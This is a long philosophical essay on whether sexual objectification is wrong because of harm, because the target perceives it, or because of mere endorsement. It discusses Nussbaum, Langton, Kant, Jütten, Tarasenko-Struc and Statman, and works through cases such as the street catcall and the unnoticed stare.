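# Sexual objectification as a moral wrong: whether it requires harm, perception or only endorsement

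## What sexual objectification is, and the rival claims about when it is wrong

To objectify someone sexually is to see, treat or depict that person as a thing for sexual use. In *After Objectification*, Vince (2024) gives the clear case of a man who, while interviewing a woman for a job, stares at her legs for much of the interview and tells her she would be much prettier if she smiled. People also objectify others with pictures. In April 1995, Playboy printed three photographs of the actress Nicollette Sheridan at a celebrity tennis tournament, her skirt hiked up and her underwear showing, with the caption "Why We Love Tennis". Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, reads the caption as reducing a skilled player to a body for men to use.

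Immanuel Kant thought that sexual desire, outside monogamous marriage, turns the loved person into an object of appetite, whom the lover afterwards throws aside like a sucked lemon. Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, American feminists who campaigned against pornography, adopted much of Kant's language but blamed inequality between men and women rather than desire itself. By the time Nussbaum wrote, the word "objectification" had spread from feminist theory into ordinary talk about advertisements, films and other people's attitudes, usually as a reproach.

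Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong for an interviewer to sexually objectify a candidate. The wrong may lie in the harm he does her, in how he sees her, or in her having to know that he sees her that way. Or it may be enough that he acts as though treating her this way were acceptable, whatever the consequences.

### The features of objectification

Nussbaum asks what treating a person as a thing involves, and lists seven features:

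- instrumentality: using her as a tool for one's own purposes
- denial of autonomy: treating her as lacking self-determination
- inertness: treating her as lacking agency, and perhaps activity too
- fungibility: treating her as interchangeable with other people or with things
- violability: treating her as something one may smash or break into
- ownership: treating her as property that someone can buy or sell
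- denial of subjectivity: treating her experiences and feelings as something one need not take into account

The philosopher Rae Langton added three more in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* sets beside Nussbaum's:

- reduction to body: identifying her with her body or its parts
- reduction to appearance: treating her mainly in terms of how she looks or strikes the senses
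- silencing: treating her as if she could not speak

"Treating a person as an object" does not always mean the same thing, because Nussbaum's seven features can occur separately, even in how we treat real objects. We treat a ballpoint pen in nearly all seven ways. We treat a Monet painting as owned and without feelings, but not as interchangeable with other paintings or as something its owner may casually break up. A word processor is a good tool because it is not inert. Some of the features are still linked, since Nussbaum thinks that treating someone as a mere tool probably also means treating her as lacking autonomy.

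For this reason Nussbaum calls objectification a "relatively loose cluster-term". People sometimes apply it when only one feature is present, and more often when several are, but no single feature is always required. Langton's version of the rule, quoted in Jütten's *Sexual Objectification* (2016), is that a case must have a vague "sufficiently many" of the listed features. The interviewer reduces the candidate to her body and looks, and he may well be discounting her feelings, but he does not treat her as inert or as anyone's property. As Vince points out, he also does not treat her as he would a statue, since her behaviour and apparent mood still matter to him somewhat.

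The philosopher Lina Papadaki objects that this concept is too broad. If any instrumental treatment counts as objectification, we objectify nearly everyone we meet, as a passenger does when using a taxi driver to get across town. Raja Halwani would count only treatment and behaviour, so that a man who merely regards a woman sexually does not objectify her. Nancy Bauer doubts that any list of criteria can work, because people who share the feminist outlook the term belongs to will recognise objectification when they see it, and a list won't teach anyone else to do so.

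Jütten disagrees with Nussbaum more fundamentally. He attributes to her what he calls the instrumentalisation account, on which objectifying someone is essentially using them, and using people is sometimes harmless. Jütten prefers an imposition account, on which sexually objectifying a woman means imposing on her the social status of sex object, which marks her as someone for men to use. In his view, this is always wrong.

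Much of this is a dispute about how far the word should reach, and the moral question survives whichever way it goes. If Halwani is right, the man who only looks is not objectifying anyone, but one can still ask whether he does anything wrong. If Jütten is right, no objectification is innocent, and the work moves to deciding which acts impose the status. Nussbaum's broad usage has the advantage of keeping two questions apart, whether an act objectifies and whether it is wrong. (The second, in her view, depends heavily on context.)

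### Harm, wronging and bare wronging

Most of the arguments about objectification depend on distinguishing harm from wrong, which are easily confused. Vince defines harm as "a setback to a welfare interest". Welfare interests include health, freedom from pain, emotional stability, friendship and a minimum income. A person can be harmed without knowing it. If someone spreads vicious rumours about me and my community shuns me, I have been harmed even if I never learn why my friends stopped calling, or that things could have gone better.

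To wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to that particular person, who then has a complaint. One can harm someone without wronging them. In the standard example, which Bowen and Goodrich (2025) use in *In defense of no one*, a defender justifiably injures a culpable attacker, who is worse off but has no complaint.

Many philosophers also think that an act can be wrong without wronging anybody. Bowen and Goodrich mention a woman who chooses to destroy the Grand Canyon, but they prefer another case. Alma adopts a policy that uses up resources, so that life several centuries from now is much poorer than it might have been, though still worth living. Her policy also changes who gets born. The people who live those poorer lives would never have existed under the better policy, so she has not made them worse off. Bowen and Goodrich conclude that Alma acts impermissibly but wrongs no one.

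The remaining combination, a wronging without a harm, matters most for objectification. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) quotes the usual example, which comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a trespasser enters your home with burglary keys that do not damage the locks, and naps in your bed. He brings a hairnet and lint-free, hypoallergenic pyjamas, weighs too little to wear the mattress, and leaves everything clean. He has not harmed you in any ordinary sense, yet he seems to have wronged you. The philosopher David Owens calls an act that wrongs someone without harming anyone a bare wronging.

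Whether there are any bare wrongings is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how broadly "harm" is defined. Healey notes a possible reply that you have an interest in controlling who uses your bed, and the trespasser sets that interest back even if your life goes no differently afterwards. Vince's definition could support this reply, since her list of welfare interests includes some freedom from interference. But broadening harm in this way weakens the claim that every wrong involves one. If taking a liberty with someone is already a harm, people who believe in bare wronging have little reason to object to that claim. It is worth arguing about only if "harm" keeps roughly its everyday meaning, which covers things like distress, injury, lost reputation or lost opportunity.

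### The rival claims

The interviewer's conduct has everything in it at once. He sees the candidate as a sexual object, she can tell, she is probably distressed and may lose the job, and he acts as if all this were acceptable. Any of these might be what makes it wrong. The rival claims are as follows:

- Sexual objectification is wrong only if it harms someone.
- Sexual objectification is wrong only if someone perceives it.
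- Sexual objectification is wrong if it endorses treating someone as a sexual object, and it needs nothing more than that to be wrong.

The harm claim has an obvious attraction, which is that it points to somebody who is worse off. Vince adds a reason why feminists in particular might prefer to talk about harms. Judgements of right and wrong in sexual matters lean on social norms, and those norms are often what feminists want to question. MacKinnon attacked obscenity law on much this ground, saying that its ideas of good and bad missed the injury that pornography does to women. (Vince does not say that every wrong is a harm, and leaves harmless wrongs, if there are any, for others to examine.)

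Defenders of the harm claim can also argue that an act constitutes a harm, rather than causing one afterwards. Kirkpatrick (2026) formulates the harm-based view to include both possibilities in *Deepfakes at face value*, a paper on AI-manipulated images of real people. Jütten thinks that imposing sex object status on women constitutes a harm, because it damages their autonomy and equal standing even when no man goes on to use them.

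The perception claim can mean that the wrong depends on somebody seeing the target as a sexual object, whether that is the person who acts or someone who later looks at a picture, or that it depends on the target knowing about it. Somebody can see her this way without her knowing. *Objectification and Domination* (Tarasenko-Struc 2021) discusses a passage in which the philosopher Sandra Lee Bartky imagines men calling out to her in the street and observes that they "could, after all, have enjoyed me in silence". Had they done so, they would have seen her as a sexual object, but she would not have been aware of it.

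A man can also treat a woman as a sexual object without seeing her as one. Suppose he whistles at her only because his friends dared him to, and feels no sexual interest in her. She knows that he is treating her as a sexual object. The case is plausible, since Bartky found it unclear what part arousal plays in such encounters. So someone who thinks seeing-as is essential will condemn the silent men more readily than the man who took the dare, and someone who thinks the woman's awareness is essential will do the opposite.

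To endorse sexual objectification is to take the stance that it is acceptable to treat someone as a sexual object. One can take this stance in thought, in action or by making an image, and it is different from believing that the person *is* an object. Statman (2025), in *Sexual Objectification and Two Notions of Denial*, points out that a guest who says a hotel treated her like a queen does not suppose that the staff took her for royalty. Statman argues against Nussbaum's list that "denial of autonomy" misdescribes what men do when they stare at women, because they hardly ever believe that women lack autonomy. That may be a fair objection to the list, but it does not affect the endorsement claim, which concerns what a man thinks he may do to a woman, whatever he thinks she is.

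Endorsing objectification also differs from seeing someone as a body. A man may catch himself seeing a colleague that way and think he ought not to. A picture editor with no sexual interest in women can still endorse objectification by choosing the tennis photographs and writing the caption.

The harm claim and both versions of the perception claim give necessary conditions for the wrong, and a person could hold all three together. The endorsement claim conflicts with each of them because if endorsement is sufficient for the wrong, neither harm nor perception can be required. In its strict form, the endorsement claim also makes endorsement necessary.

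It also matters whether "wrong" means that the act wrongs the woman concerned. A man might endorse the sexual use of women in general and so, rather like Alma, do something bad that no particular woman has grounds to complain of. There may also be more than one wrong. *Objectified Women and Fetishized Objects* distinguishes moral, political and epistemic senses of objectification and assigns a wrong to each. Moral objectification is treating a person as primarily a sexual object, political objectification is women's counting socially as instruments of men's pleasure, and epistemic objectification is believing that a person is as one desires her to be.

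### Testing the claims with cases

Ordinary cases like the interview contain all the candidate conditions together, so we cannot tell from them which one makes the act wrong. The usual method is to construct a case that lacks one condition. If the case still seems wrong, that counts against the claim that the missing condition is necessary. The trespasser case does this by removing the damage and the discovery. Kirkpatrick uses the same method to test the suggestion that pornographic deepfakes are wrong because they belong to a wider system of oppressing women. He changes the victim to a rich, white, heterosexual man, who still seems to be wronged. Oppression therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though Kirkpatrick accepts that it helps to explain how serious most real cases are.

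A successful case of this sort shows only that a condition is not necessary for an act to be wrong. Harm, for example, may still make a wrong far worse, and may be enough to make an act wrong in other cases. Nor does the case identify what does make the act wrong. Healey suggests that people's interests may explain why there is a rule against entering their homes, even though a trespasser can sometimes break the rule without setting back any interest. If that is right, harm could be absent from an individual case and still be the reason the rule exists. Owens instead treats the rare harmless cases as the central ones for analysis. Healey leaves open which method is right.

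The argument also depends on the intuition, which can mislead in at least two ways. First, readers may accept that nobody will ever find out but still respond to the risk that someone will, because that risk is nearly always present in real life. Second, a case counts against a principle only if the principle has less support than the judgment about the case. Bowen and Goodrich acknowledge that if they had begun with good reasons for the principle they attack, readers might have concluded that Alma must have wronged someone after all. They therefore also argue that the principle has little independent support, and anyone who uses a case against the harm claim must do the same.

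Sometimes people do not share the intuition that an act is wrong. Kirkpatrick thinks it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake that nobody else will ever see, but acknowledges "a genuine intuition stalemate" with those who find it no worse than a fantasy. He offers his explanation of why it is wrong to readers who already agree that it is.

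## Lovers who use each other's bodies: when objectification is not wrong

Kant thought that sexual desire makes the loved person an object of appetite. On this view, sex is wrong even between two people who both want it, unless they are married to each other. Few people now accept that, but many later writers on objectification either adapt his argument or try to avoid its conclusion.

### Kant's argument

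In *Duties towards the Body in Respect of Sexual Impulse*, translated from ethics lectures he gave between 1775 and 1780, Kant (1963) allows a man to use another's hands, feet or all his powers for his own purposes if the other consents. He thinks sexual desire is different because it is an appetite for the other person, not for any work or service.

Kant relies on the principle that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means. He uses "humanity" to mean a person's rational nature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. He thinks that someone who acts on sexual desire alone violates this principle, because a man who desires a woman wants her because she is a woman and is not concerned with her also being human. He accepts that love may accompany desire, and that love includes caring about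 the other's happiness, but he thinks desire itself includes no such care.

Kant says little about why desire should shut out concern for the other person. Nussbaum suggests he thinks sexual sensation is so acute that it drives out every other thought, including any thought of what the partner is feeling. On this reading, each person can see the other only as a set of useful parts until the act is over, and both are so eager for satisfaction that they volunteer to be treated this way.

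According to Kant, consent alone does not make it permissible for people to use each other's bodies for sex. Only things can be property, so a person, who is not a thing, does not own herself and has no right to hand herself over, or even to sell a tooth. He applies this even to a couple who want each other only for sex, with no money involved, and who otherwise keep their rights and freedom, though he admits that there seems to be nothing unsuitable in their arrangement. He argues that body and self form a unity, so whoever enjoys part of a person enjoys the whole person. The couple's agreement covers only a part, so each uses the whole of the other without a right to it, and thereby makes the other into a thing.

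Kant thinks marriage solves the problem by providing the missing right. I can acquire a right over your whole person only by giving you the same right over mine, and in this exchange I "win myself back". Kant also rules out polygamy because the exchange must be equal, and a man with two wives would receive two whole persons while giving each wife only half of himself.

Kant complains that philosophers usually condemn sexual conduct for the damage it does to the body or to society. If that were the whole objection, he says, anyone who could avoid the damage could do whatever he wanted. He thinks unmarried lovers dishonour each other's humanity even if both are happy afterwards, so he is an early opponent of the claim that sexual objectification is wrong only if it harms someone.

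### Where the argument fails

It is hard to believe that people turn their sexual partners into things. Halwani, whose reply appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says this rarely happens except in rape, since we usually know our partners are human and keep that in mind. He suggests that Kant could make a weaker claim, that sexual desire can be strong enough to make reason its tool, so that people sometimes endanger their dignity by undermining their own judgement. This is much more plausible, but it doesn't support Kant's conclusion, because it applies only to some people some of the time and gives no reason to think that two clear-headed lovers wrong each other.

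The argument from the unity of body and person also seems to prove too much. If using part of someone amounts to using all of them, then a traveller who hires a porter to carry a suitcase uses the whole porter, and Kant allows such hiring. He could reply that sexual appetite, unlike the traveller's need, is for the person and not for a service. But that reply is hard to reconcile with his claim that sexual desire is directed at the other's sex and not at the other as a human being.

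Kant's remedy, marriage, is also odd. On Nussbaum's reading, desire still drives out respect during sex between spouses, and marriage only guarantees respect in the rest of their life together. This is a large concession, because it means the same act can be degrading or innocent depending on the relationship around it. Kant then needs a further reason to think that only a legal contract in which each spouse becomes the other's property could provide the right relationship.

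### Nussbaum's cases

Nussbaum thinks that whether objectification is wrong depends almost entirely on context. In her simplest example, which is not sexual, she is lying on a bed with her lover and uses his stomach as a pillow. She sees nothing wrong with this so long as he consents (or, if he is asleep, she reasonably believes he would not mind), it causes him no pain, and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. In a footnote, she suggests also considering whether she is stopping him from doing things that matter to him, such as getting up to eat or reading a book.

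Nussbaum then considers how the same remark changes with the speaker. A man tells a woman who is leaving town for an important interview that she needn't go, because she could just send some pictures. From an acquaintance this is almost certainly insulting, since it suggests that her looks are all she has to offer. If her lover says it in bed, we need to know how he treats her otherwise. If he regularly belittles her work, Nussbaum thinks the remark is worse than it would be from a stranger. If he respects her work and is telling her that he finds her attractive and wishes she would stay, it may not reduce her to her looks. It may even be welcome from a close friend, if she is sure of his respect and wishes he would sometimes notice her body.

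The literary cases are more extreme. In D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, Connie and the gamekeeper Mellors identify each other with their genitals, to which Mellors gives joking names. For a while they put aside their individuality and, in a sense, their autonomy. Nussbaum thinks that this adds something to how each sees the other. She points out that the objectification is mutual and takes place between people who respect each other and are roughly equal socially. (They belong to different classes, but she judges that a working-class man in England at that time had about as much social power as an upper-class woman.)

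Nussbaum contrasts these lovers with Macrae, a character in the pornographic novel *Isabelle and Véronique*, who violently assaults Isabelle while she sleeps. In the novel, she wakes and finds that she wants him to continue. Her apparent agreement doesn't change Nussbaum's verdict, partly because the whole book presents women as existing for men to use and treats their wanting it as a convenient fact about them. Nussbaum does not object to pain or surrender as such, and she thinks consensual sadomasochism could in principle resemble what Lawrence describes. Isabelle and the lover used as a pillow are both asleep and neither has said yes, but only the pillow lover's partner has good reason to think the sleeper would not mind.

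At the end of Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, the wealthy collector Adam Verver and his daughter Maggie contemplate their spouses as if they were fine pieces of furniture, which lets them avoid asking whether their spouses are in pain. Nussbaum finds the Ververs the most sinister of the characters she discusses, though they do nothing sexual in the scene she quotes. She uses it to question whether sexual desire is the source of objectification, because the Ververs learned this attitude from buying things. The scene is also awkward for Kant, since both marriages are monogamous.

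Mutual respect doesn't fully explain all of Nussbaum's verdicts. In James Joyce's *Ulysses*, Molly Bloom thinks of her lover Blazes Boylan mainly as a collection of outsized body parts and never wonders what he feels. Nussbaum judges her leniently, partly because Molly has little power and knows that Boylan regards her in much the same way. Those reasons might excuse Molly, but they don't show that either lover respects the other. Nussbaum uses "context" to cover many considerations and gives no rule for weighing them against each other.

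### Tools and mere tools

Nussbaum says the pillow example shows that using people can be innocent, but near the end of her article she says that treating people as tools is "always morally problematic". Papadaki (2012), in *Understanding Objectification*, argues that Nussbaum uses one word for two things. Treating someone as a tool is common and often harmless, as when we use teachers to learn or friends for company. Kant's principle forbids treating someone as a *mere* tool, which denies their humanity. Papadaki takes Nussbaum's warning to be only about treating people as mere tools, which makes Nussbaum's position consistent.

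Papadaki also thinks Nussbaum singles out use unfairly. Nussbaum compares Macrae, who treats Isabelle as nothing but an instrument, with lovers who set aside each other's autonomy for an hour, so Macrae comes out worse. A fair comparison would pair extreme use with, say, a complete and lasting denial of someone's autonomy, and Papadaki argues that all seven of Nussbaum's features deny a person's humanity when they are this extreme. If she is right, use is not special among the ways of objectifying someone.

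Nussbaum says instrumentalisation is completely absent between Connie and Mellors. Papadaki says they do treat each other as instruments during sex, but never merely as instruments. If Nussbaum is right, we can't use the Lawrence case to judge whether sexual use can be innocent, and only the pillow example remains. Papadaki's description seems to me a more natural account of ordinary sex, in which people use each other's bodies for pleasure while caring whether the other is enjoying it.

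We may even want to be useful to others. Leslie Green, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, observes that people who are old, severely disabled or long unemployed often fear above all that they are no longer of use to anyone. We may similarly want to be desired. Bartky, quoted in McLeod's *Mere and Partial Means* (2003), says that in a sexual embrace a woman might want to be "nothing but a sexually intoxicating body", and that a compliment on her mathematical ability would then be absurdly out of place. In *The Ethical Significance of Being an Erotic Object*, Ward and Anderson (2022) go further and argue, drawing on Simone de Beauvoir, that feeling oneself to be the object of another's desire is part of sexual agency. They hold that perceiving someone as an erotic object is morally neutral, and that the wrong lies in pretending that she is the sort of object that has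 no agency.

Using someone may be wrong even when it does not amount to merely using them. McLeod objects that feminists have concentrated on absolute cases, such as Bartky's example of an interviewer who stares at a woman's breasts throughout and to whom she is "a bosom, not a job candidate". McLeod asks about the woman who is both. Her interviewer might stare at her breasts but also read her work carefully and offer her the job. He would not have treated her merely as an object, but she would still have a complaint.

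### Whether the innocent cases deserve the name

Halwani would rather deny that the lovers objectify each other than perform "mental gymnastics" to show that they do and that it is all right. Papadaki worries that if "objectification" no longer implies that something is wrong, campaigns against the harmful kind may become harder to wage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also complains that Nussbaum does not say clearly when one feature is enough for something to count as objectification. These are reasonable points about a political word, but we still need to know why the lovers' conduct is innocent, whatever we call it.

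In *Sexual Use*, Soble takes seriously what he calls the Kantian sex problem, that people having sex use each other as mere instruments and lose some of their own rational control, and he rejects various proposed solutions. Elsewhere he denies that persons have the higher status that objectification supposedly takes from them. He argues that people "are not as grand as we make them out to be", so treating them as objects puts them where they already belong, and he sees nothing wrong with treating pornographic models this way.

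Soble's view that people have no higher status is hard to accept, and it would not excuse Macrae anyway, since he hurts Isabelle whatever her status is. But one can reject that view and still agree with Soble that nobody loses a higher status by being objectified. Dworkin wrote that women used as less than human become less than human. Jean Hampton replies that a sexist society can degrade a woman without reducing her real worth. On this view, the objectifier fails to acknowledge worth that the other person still has, whereas the lovers acknowledge each other's.

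### Whether consent is the dividing line

The simplest explanation of the difference between Macrae and the lovers is that the lovers consent. *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs* (Rees and Ichikawa 2024) uses "consent" to mean permitting something that one would otherwise have a right against. A surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to the operation, and a lover may use the body of someone who has agreed to that. This explains a great deal, and it is simpler than Kant's answer because one can give permission without selling oneself or becoming anybody's property.

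MacKinnon and Dworkin doubt that women's consent to being used by men can be genuine while men have so much more power. Women may agree because their alternatives are poor, or because they have learned to find domination arousing. McLeod thinks this is why Nussbaum requires rough equality as well as consent, since equality spares us from deciding whether a subordinate person really agrees. McLeod adds that equality between two partners may not be enough, because a woman's wish to be a sexual object may itself be an adaptation to a sexist society. Nussbaum accepts that such claims are difficult to settle, but finds it implausible that they hold in every case. I think she is right, and the sceptics can agree, since Dworkin herself thought that the lovemaking of gay men in James Baldwin's work escaped the problem.

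Rees and Ichikawa describe a different kind of case, in which the consent is real but the wrong remains. Taylor, a 20-year-old student, becomes infatuated with Gregory, her professor, who is in his mid-40s. He notices and encourages it, adding personal messages and then innuendo to his academic feedback. When he "accidentally" admits that he is attracted to her, she kisses him, and they have a secret affair for a couple of months. Rees and Ichikawa think Taylor consented, because she wanted the affair and was in a good position to know whether she agreed to it. Many people would say that the difference in power made consent impossible, but Rees and Ichikawa argue that telling her this later denies that she was a competent adult. They call this "agential demotion" and regard it as a second injury.

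They are more confident that Gregory wronged Taylor than about why. They suggest that he had special duties of care as her teacher and as her lover, and that such affairs hurt students so often that he could foresee she would regret it. They add that bringing about such a situation plausibly wrongs someone even if no harm follows, which would make some of these affairs bare wrongings. The case shows that we cannot infer from a person's consent that she has no complaint. It does not show that *objectifying* someone can wrong her even when she consents to it, since Gregory need not have treated Taylor as a thing.

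Consent is very important, though it does not settle every case, and it can make it permissible to use someone. Using someone as a means is not enough to make an act wrong. This is a problem for the simplest form of the endorsement claim, because two lovers who happily use each other's bodies think it acceptable to treat each other as sexual objects, and they are not wrong to think so. If endorsement is enough for a wrong, what is endorsed must be narrower, such as treating a person as a sexual object whether or not she wants it, or as though she were nothing else.

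## The catcall and the silent stare: whether the person looked at must know

Lovers generally know how their partners see them and welcome it, but Bartky does not welcome being made to know how the men who call out to her in the street see her. The men could have looked in silence, but she thinks they call out because "I must be made to see myself as they see me." She compares the experience to a forced apology and suspects that it has less to do with healthy desire than with "a ritual of subjugation".

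If sexual objectification is wrong only when its target knows about it, a man who stares silently at a woman does nothing wrong as long as she never notices.

### Why it matters that she knows

Tarasenko-Struc thinks that a woman's awareness of being objectified can be part of the wrong itself. Knowing can also hurt her. She may be frightened or embarrassed, or take another route home. But if her awareness mattered only because it caused distress, the claim that the wrong requires awareness would be a version of the claim that it requires harm.

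Tarasenko-Struc treats the catcall as what he calls recognition-seeking domination. Domination here means wrongfully using physical or psychological force on someone as an exercise of power over her will or emotions. It is recognition-seeking when the dominator wants the victim to see him in a particular way, and wants this for its own sake. On his reading, Bartky's harassers want her to acknowledge their superior power, and they succeed only if she comes to see herself as they see her.

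To isolate what the demand for recognition adds, he compares several ways of coercing someone. Suppose you force me to hand over my wallet because you want the money. That is wrong, but it is more sinister if you do it because you want to dominate me. It is worse again if you also want me to see you as more important than I am and to accept your power over me as proof, even though the only change is in what you want me to think.

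One could reply that the last version is worse only because it is more humiliating, which again reduces the wrong to distress. Tarasenko-Struc answers that humiliation, unlike an itch, is a response to a wrong. I feel humiliated because of what you have done to me, so there must already be something wrong with what you have done. He thinks the wrong is that the dominator exploits the victim's ability to take in how others see her. She needs this ability for any relationship between equals, and the dominator uses it to make her take part in her own mistreatment.

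This fits Bartky's description well, but it depends heavily on what the men want. Tarasenko-Struc notes that street harassers usually also want recognition from one another, and his definition leaves out domination aimed only at impressing onlookers. A man who whistles on a dare may not care how the woman sees him, but she hears the same whistle and has to see herself the same way. It seems better to say that making her see herself this way can wrong her whether or not the man wanted her recognition for its own sake.

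Suppose she is wearing headphones and hears nothing. The men have tried to humiliate her and failed. They may be just as blameworthy as if she had heard them, but they haven't made her see herself as they see her. So this wrong requires her awareness, though the men may have wronged her in some other way.

### Treating her as a subject

It is a little odd to call this objectification, since an object cannot be humiliated. The philosopher Kate Manne raises the problem with the much more extreme case of Elliot Rodger, who recorded a video explaining his motives before he carried out the killings at Isla Vista, California. He wanted revenge on women who, he thought, had withheld the love and sex he deserved. Manne points out that his complaint presupposed that these women had preferences, deep feelings and the freedom to choose. He addressed them directly and wanted them to fear him. Bartky's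 harassers also rely on her having a mind, because otherwise she could not understand what they were calling her.

Tarasenko-Struc replies with an example. Suppose you blackmail me into crouching on the floor so that you can sit on me like a chair. You have used me as an object. If you do it to make me suffer, you are still using me as a chair, but your purpose makes sense only if you know that I am not one. The same act can therefore treat someone as both an object and a subject, and he thinks the catcall does this. No list of ways of treating people like things will fully explain why the catcall is wrong, because seeking someone's recognition, however cruelly, is not a way of treating her like a thing.

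If he is right, a woman who does not know the men are looking is not made to see herself through their eyes, so that part of the wrong is missing. The rest of the wrong, treating her as an object, does not obviously depend on her knowing.

### Imposing a status

Jütten is more interested in what a catcall does to a woman's social standing. He starts from an idea in the work of Thomas Nagel and J. David Velleman, that we all manage how we appear to other people by showing some things and hiding others. Nagel describes a professor who is attracted to a younger colleague. The professor hides the attraction, she hides her reaction to the obvious signs of it, and they can go on working together. (The example also suggests that a woman's knowing that someone desires her is not enough to wrong her.)

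Velleman thinks we need others to recognise us as people who present themselves more than we need them to accept any particular image of us. If people do not see someone as presenting herself, they will not recognise her claims as hers, and she will find it hard to speak on her own behalf. Jütten adds that we build our images from roles that other people understand, so we also depend on which roles our society makes available.

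Suppose I take a woman for a teacher because of how she presents herself, and I am wrong. She can correct me, and I will stop treating her as one. Bartky's harassers act deliberately, not by mistake. They make a woman's sexuality the most important thing about her, however she presents herself, and they invite anyone nearby to do the same. Jütten calls this imposing a social meaning. He thinks it damages her autonomy, because it weakens her standing to make claims, and her equality with men, because a sex object has a subordinate place.

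Jütten's argument that imposition is different from use relies on Linda LeMoncheck's case of the unhappy wife. A husband makes drunken advances, assuming that a wife ought to oblige, and his wife submits although she feels like a thing without feelings. Jütten thinks she can complain that he is just using her, and also object to his view that wives exist to serve their husbands sexually. She would have the second complaint even if he always fell asleep after making his advances and never used her, and even if he sincerely admired her work as a lawyer. Jütten concludes that the second wrong is distinct from use, and that it is the one feminist critics usually mean by sexual objectification.

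The example shows that she can have a complaint when he has not used her. It is less clear that her complaint is about a *status*, since she might simply resent her husband's contempt. Jütten answers that the husband's view belongs to a set of ideas that circulate widely, and that each man who acts on them helps to keep them going. In a society without those ideas, the same husband would merely be using his wife. This makes the wrong depend on facts far outside the marriage, and Jütten accepts that the objectification of men would need a different analysis.

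Tarasenko-Struc agrees that the social meaning is part of the wrong, but thinks that objectification carries this meaning because it is the sexual use of a woman. The husband who falls asleep is a problem for this view, since he seems to convey the meaning without sexually using a woman.

### Whether she must know her status

People can acquire a status without knowing it. For example, a club can blacklist an applicant who never finds out. Jütten defines a sex object by her meaning and value in the eyes of *others*. In one of his examples, men undermine a colleague's authority at work with sexist jokes, explicit remarks and leering. They could do much of this while she is out of the room. If they then stop listening to her in meetings, her standing has fallen even if she never learns about the jokes.

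Her ignorance may even make things worse. Velleman describes two ways to respond to a racist stereotype, and Jütten adds a third. The victim can adopt the stereotype as part of her image, decide that the people who use it aren't worth dealing with, or build a public image that contradicts it. None of these works perfectly, but she has to know what people are saying before she can try any of them.

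Some of what Jütten describes requires the woman to know about it. He draws on Jan Crosthwaite and Graham Priest, who consider a feeling of powerlessness central to sexual harassment, and nobody feels powerless over something she knows nothing about. But he treats the loss of standing as a wrong in itself, and a woman can lose standing without feeling powerless.

An imposed status seems to need other people. If a man tells nobody how he sees a woman and never acts on it, it is hard to see how he has changed her standing. Jütten writes that harassment reduces women to sex objects "in the eyes of their harassers", which might cover a man who keeps quiet. But a status that exists only in one man's head and doesn't affect how anyone treats her looks more like an opinion. Jütten could reply that women as a class already have the status and that every such look helps to maintain it. But only the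 man himself could learn anything from a look that nobody notices.

### The stare nobody notices

Imagine a man on a train who stares for ten minutes at the body of a woman across the aisle. She is reading and does not notice, and neither does anyone else. He gets off without saying anything and treats women no differently afterwards. He has not hidden himself or intruded on anything private.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of objectification implies that he does not objectify her. She gives four conditions:

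- he views and treats her as an object for satisfying his desire
- where he wants her to have some property, he forces her to have it
- he believes that she has that property
- he believes that she has it by nature

Haslanger thinks an objectifier views a woman in a certain way and also has the power to make her fit that view. If men can punish women who assert themselves, for example, many women will learn to defer, and men may then conclude that women are naturally submissive. The man on the train may partly meet the first condition, but he forces nothing on the woman. Bartky's harassers come closer to Haslanger's account, since they want the woman they catcall to see herself as a body and they make her do it.

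Haslanger's conditions describe a system of male power well, and they explain how a false belief about women's nature can seem to fit the evidence. But they are very demanding as a test of single acts. A man who gropes a stranger may have no beliefs about women's nature, yet he has surely treated her as an object. So the man on the train may still be doing something wrong even though he doesn't meet all four conditions.

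The philosopher Kathleen Stock, in *Presence of Mind*, gives more weight to the looking itself. She uses the term "mind-insensitive seeing" for looking at someone with little or no attention to her mind, and argues that fashion photographs encourage it. Some show undressed women in contorted poses with blank faces. Others present women as wild animals, children with bubble gum and pigtails, rows of near-identical figures, or occasionally tables. Stock suggests that people who see women in these ways go on to use them, treat them as interchangeable and overlook what they want.

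Stock offers this as a hypothesis about causes. She worries about mind-insensitive seeing because it probably leads to harm, and in the train case no harm follows. She also thinks ways of seeing are mostly automatic and we cannot get rid of them just by choosing to, so she criticizes the images. This may excuse the man's first glance, but not ten minutes of staring, since he could look out of the window.

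Tarasenko-Struc gives a similar minimal reason for objecting to the look: a man who takes up this stance is more likely to act without regard for what the woman thinks. That is a good reason to avoid the habit, but a weak basis for saying that the man has wronged this particular woman, because he never goes on to act.

### Statman's argument about denial

The man on the train might also wrong the woman by denying her autonomy or her subjectivity, both of which are on Nussbaum's list. Rae Langton distinguishes between denying someone's autonomy in attitude and actively violating it. A doctor may regard a patient as something to manage or cure, yet make sure to get her consent. A sadistic rapist knows that his victim can choose and wants to override her choice. If the man on the train denies the woman's autonomy at all, he does so only in his attitude.

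Statman thinks that he does not deny it in any sense. Taking the male sexual gaze as the standard case of objectification, he argues as follows:

1. To deny something is either to believe that it is false, which he calls epistemic denial, or to forbid or prevent it, which he calls performative denial. An official who denies a traveller entry to a country does the second.
2. Both kinds of denial are all or nothing. Someone who thinks that a person's autonomy is limited does not deny that she has any.
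3. Men who stare at women do not believe that women lack autonomy. They have mothers, sisters and female colleagues, and we can explain why they stare without crediting them with a hidden belief.
4. They do not forbid women to be autonomous either. They have no authority to do so, and a look cannot forbid anything.
5. Nor do they prevent it. Autonomy here means the ability to reflect on one's life and decide how to live. Staring may make this harder for some women in some circumstances, but it does not destroy the ability.
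6. The sexual gaze therefore does not deny women's autonomy.

He argues the same way about subjectivity. A man who stares at a woman does not believe that she has no thoughts or feelings, and he cannot stop her having them. If his staring upsets her, that is evidence that she has thoughts and feelings.

Statman also rejects Langton's example of the doctor. The doctor focuses on the patient's body because that is the best way to treat it, and never supposes that the patient has no will of her own. People likewise focus on someone's chess skills or unusual height without denying that there is more to the person.

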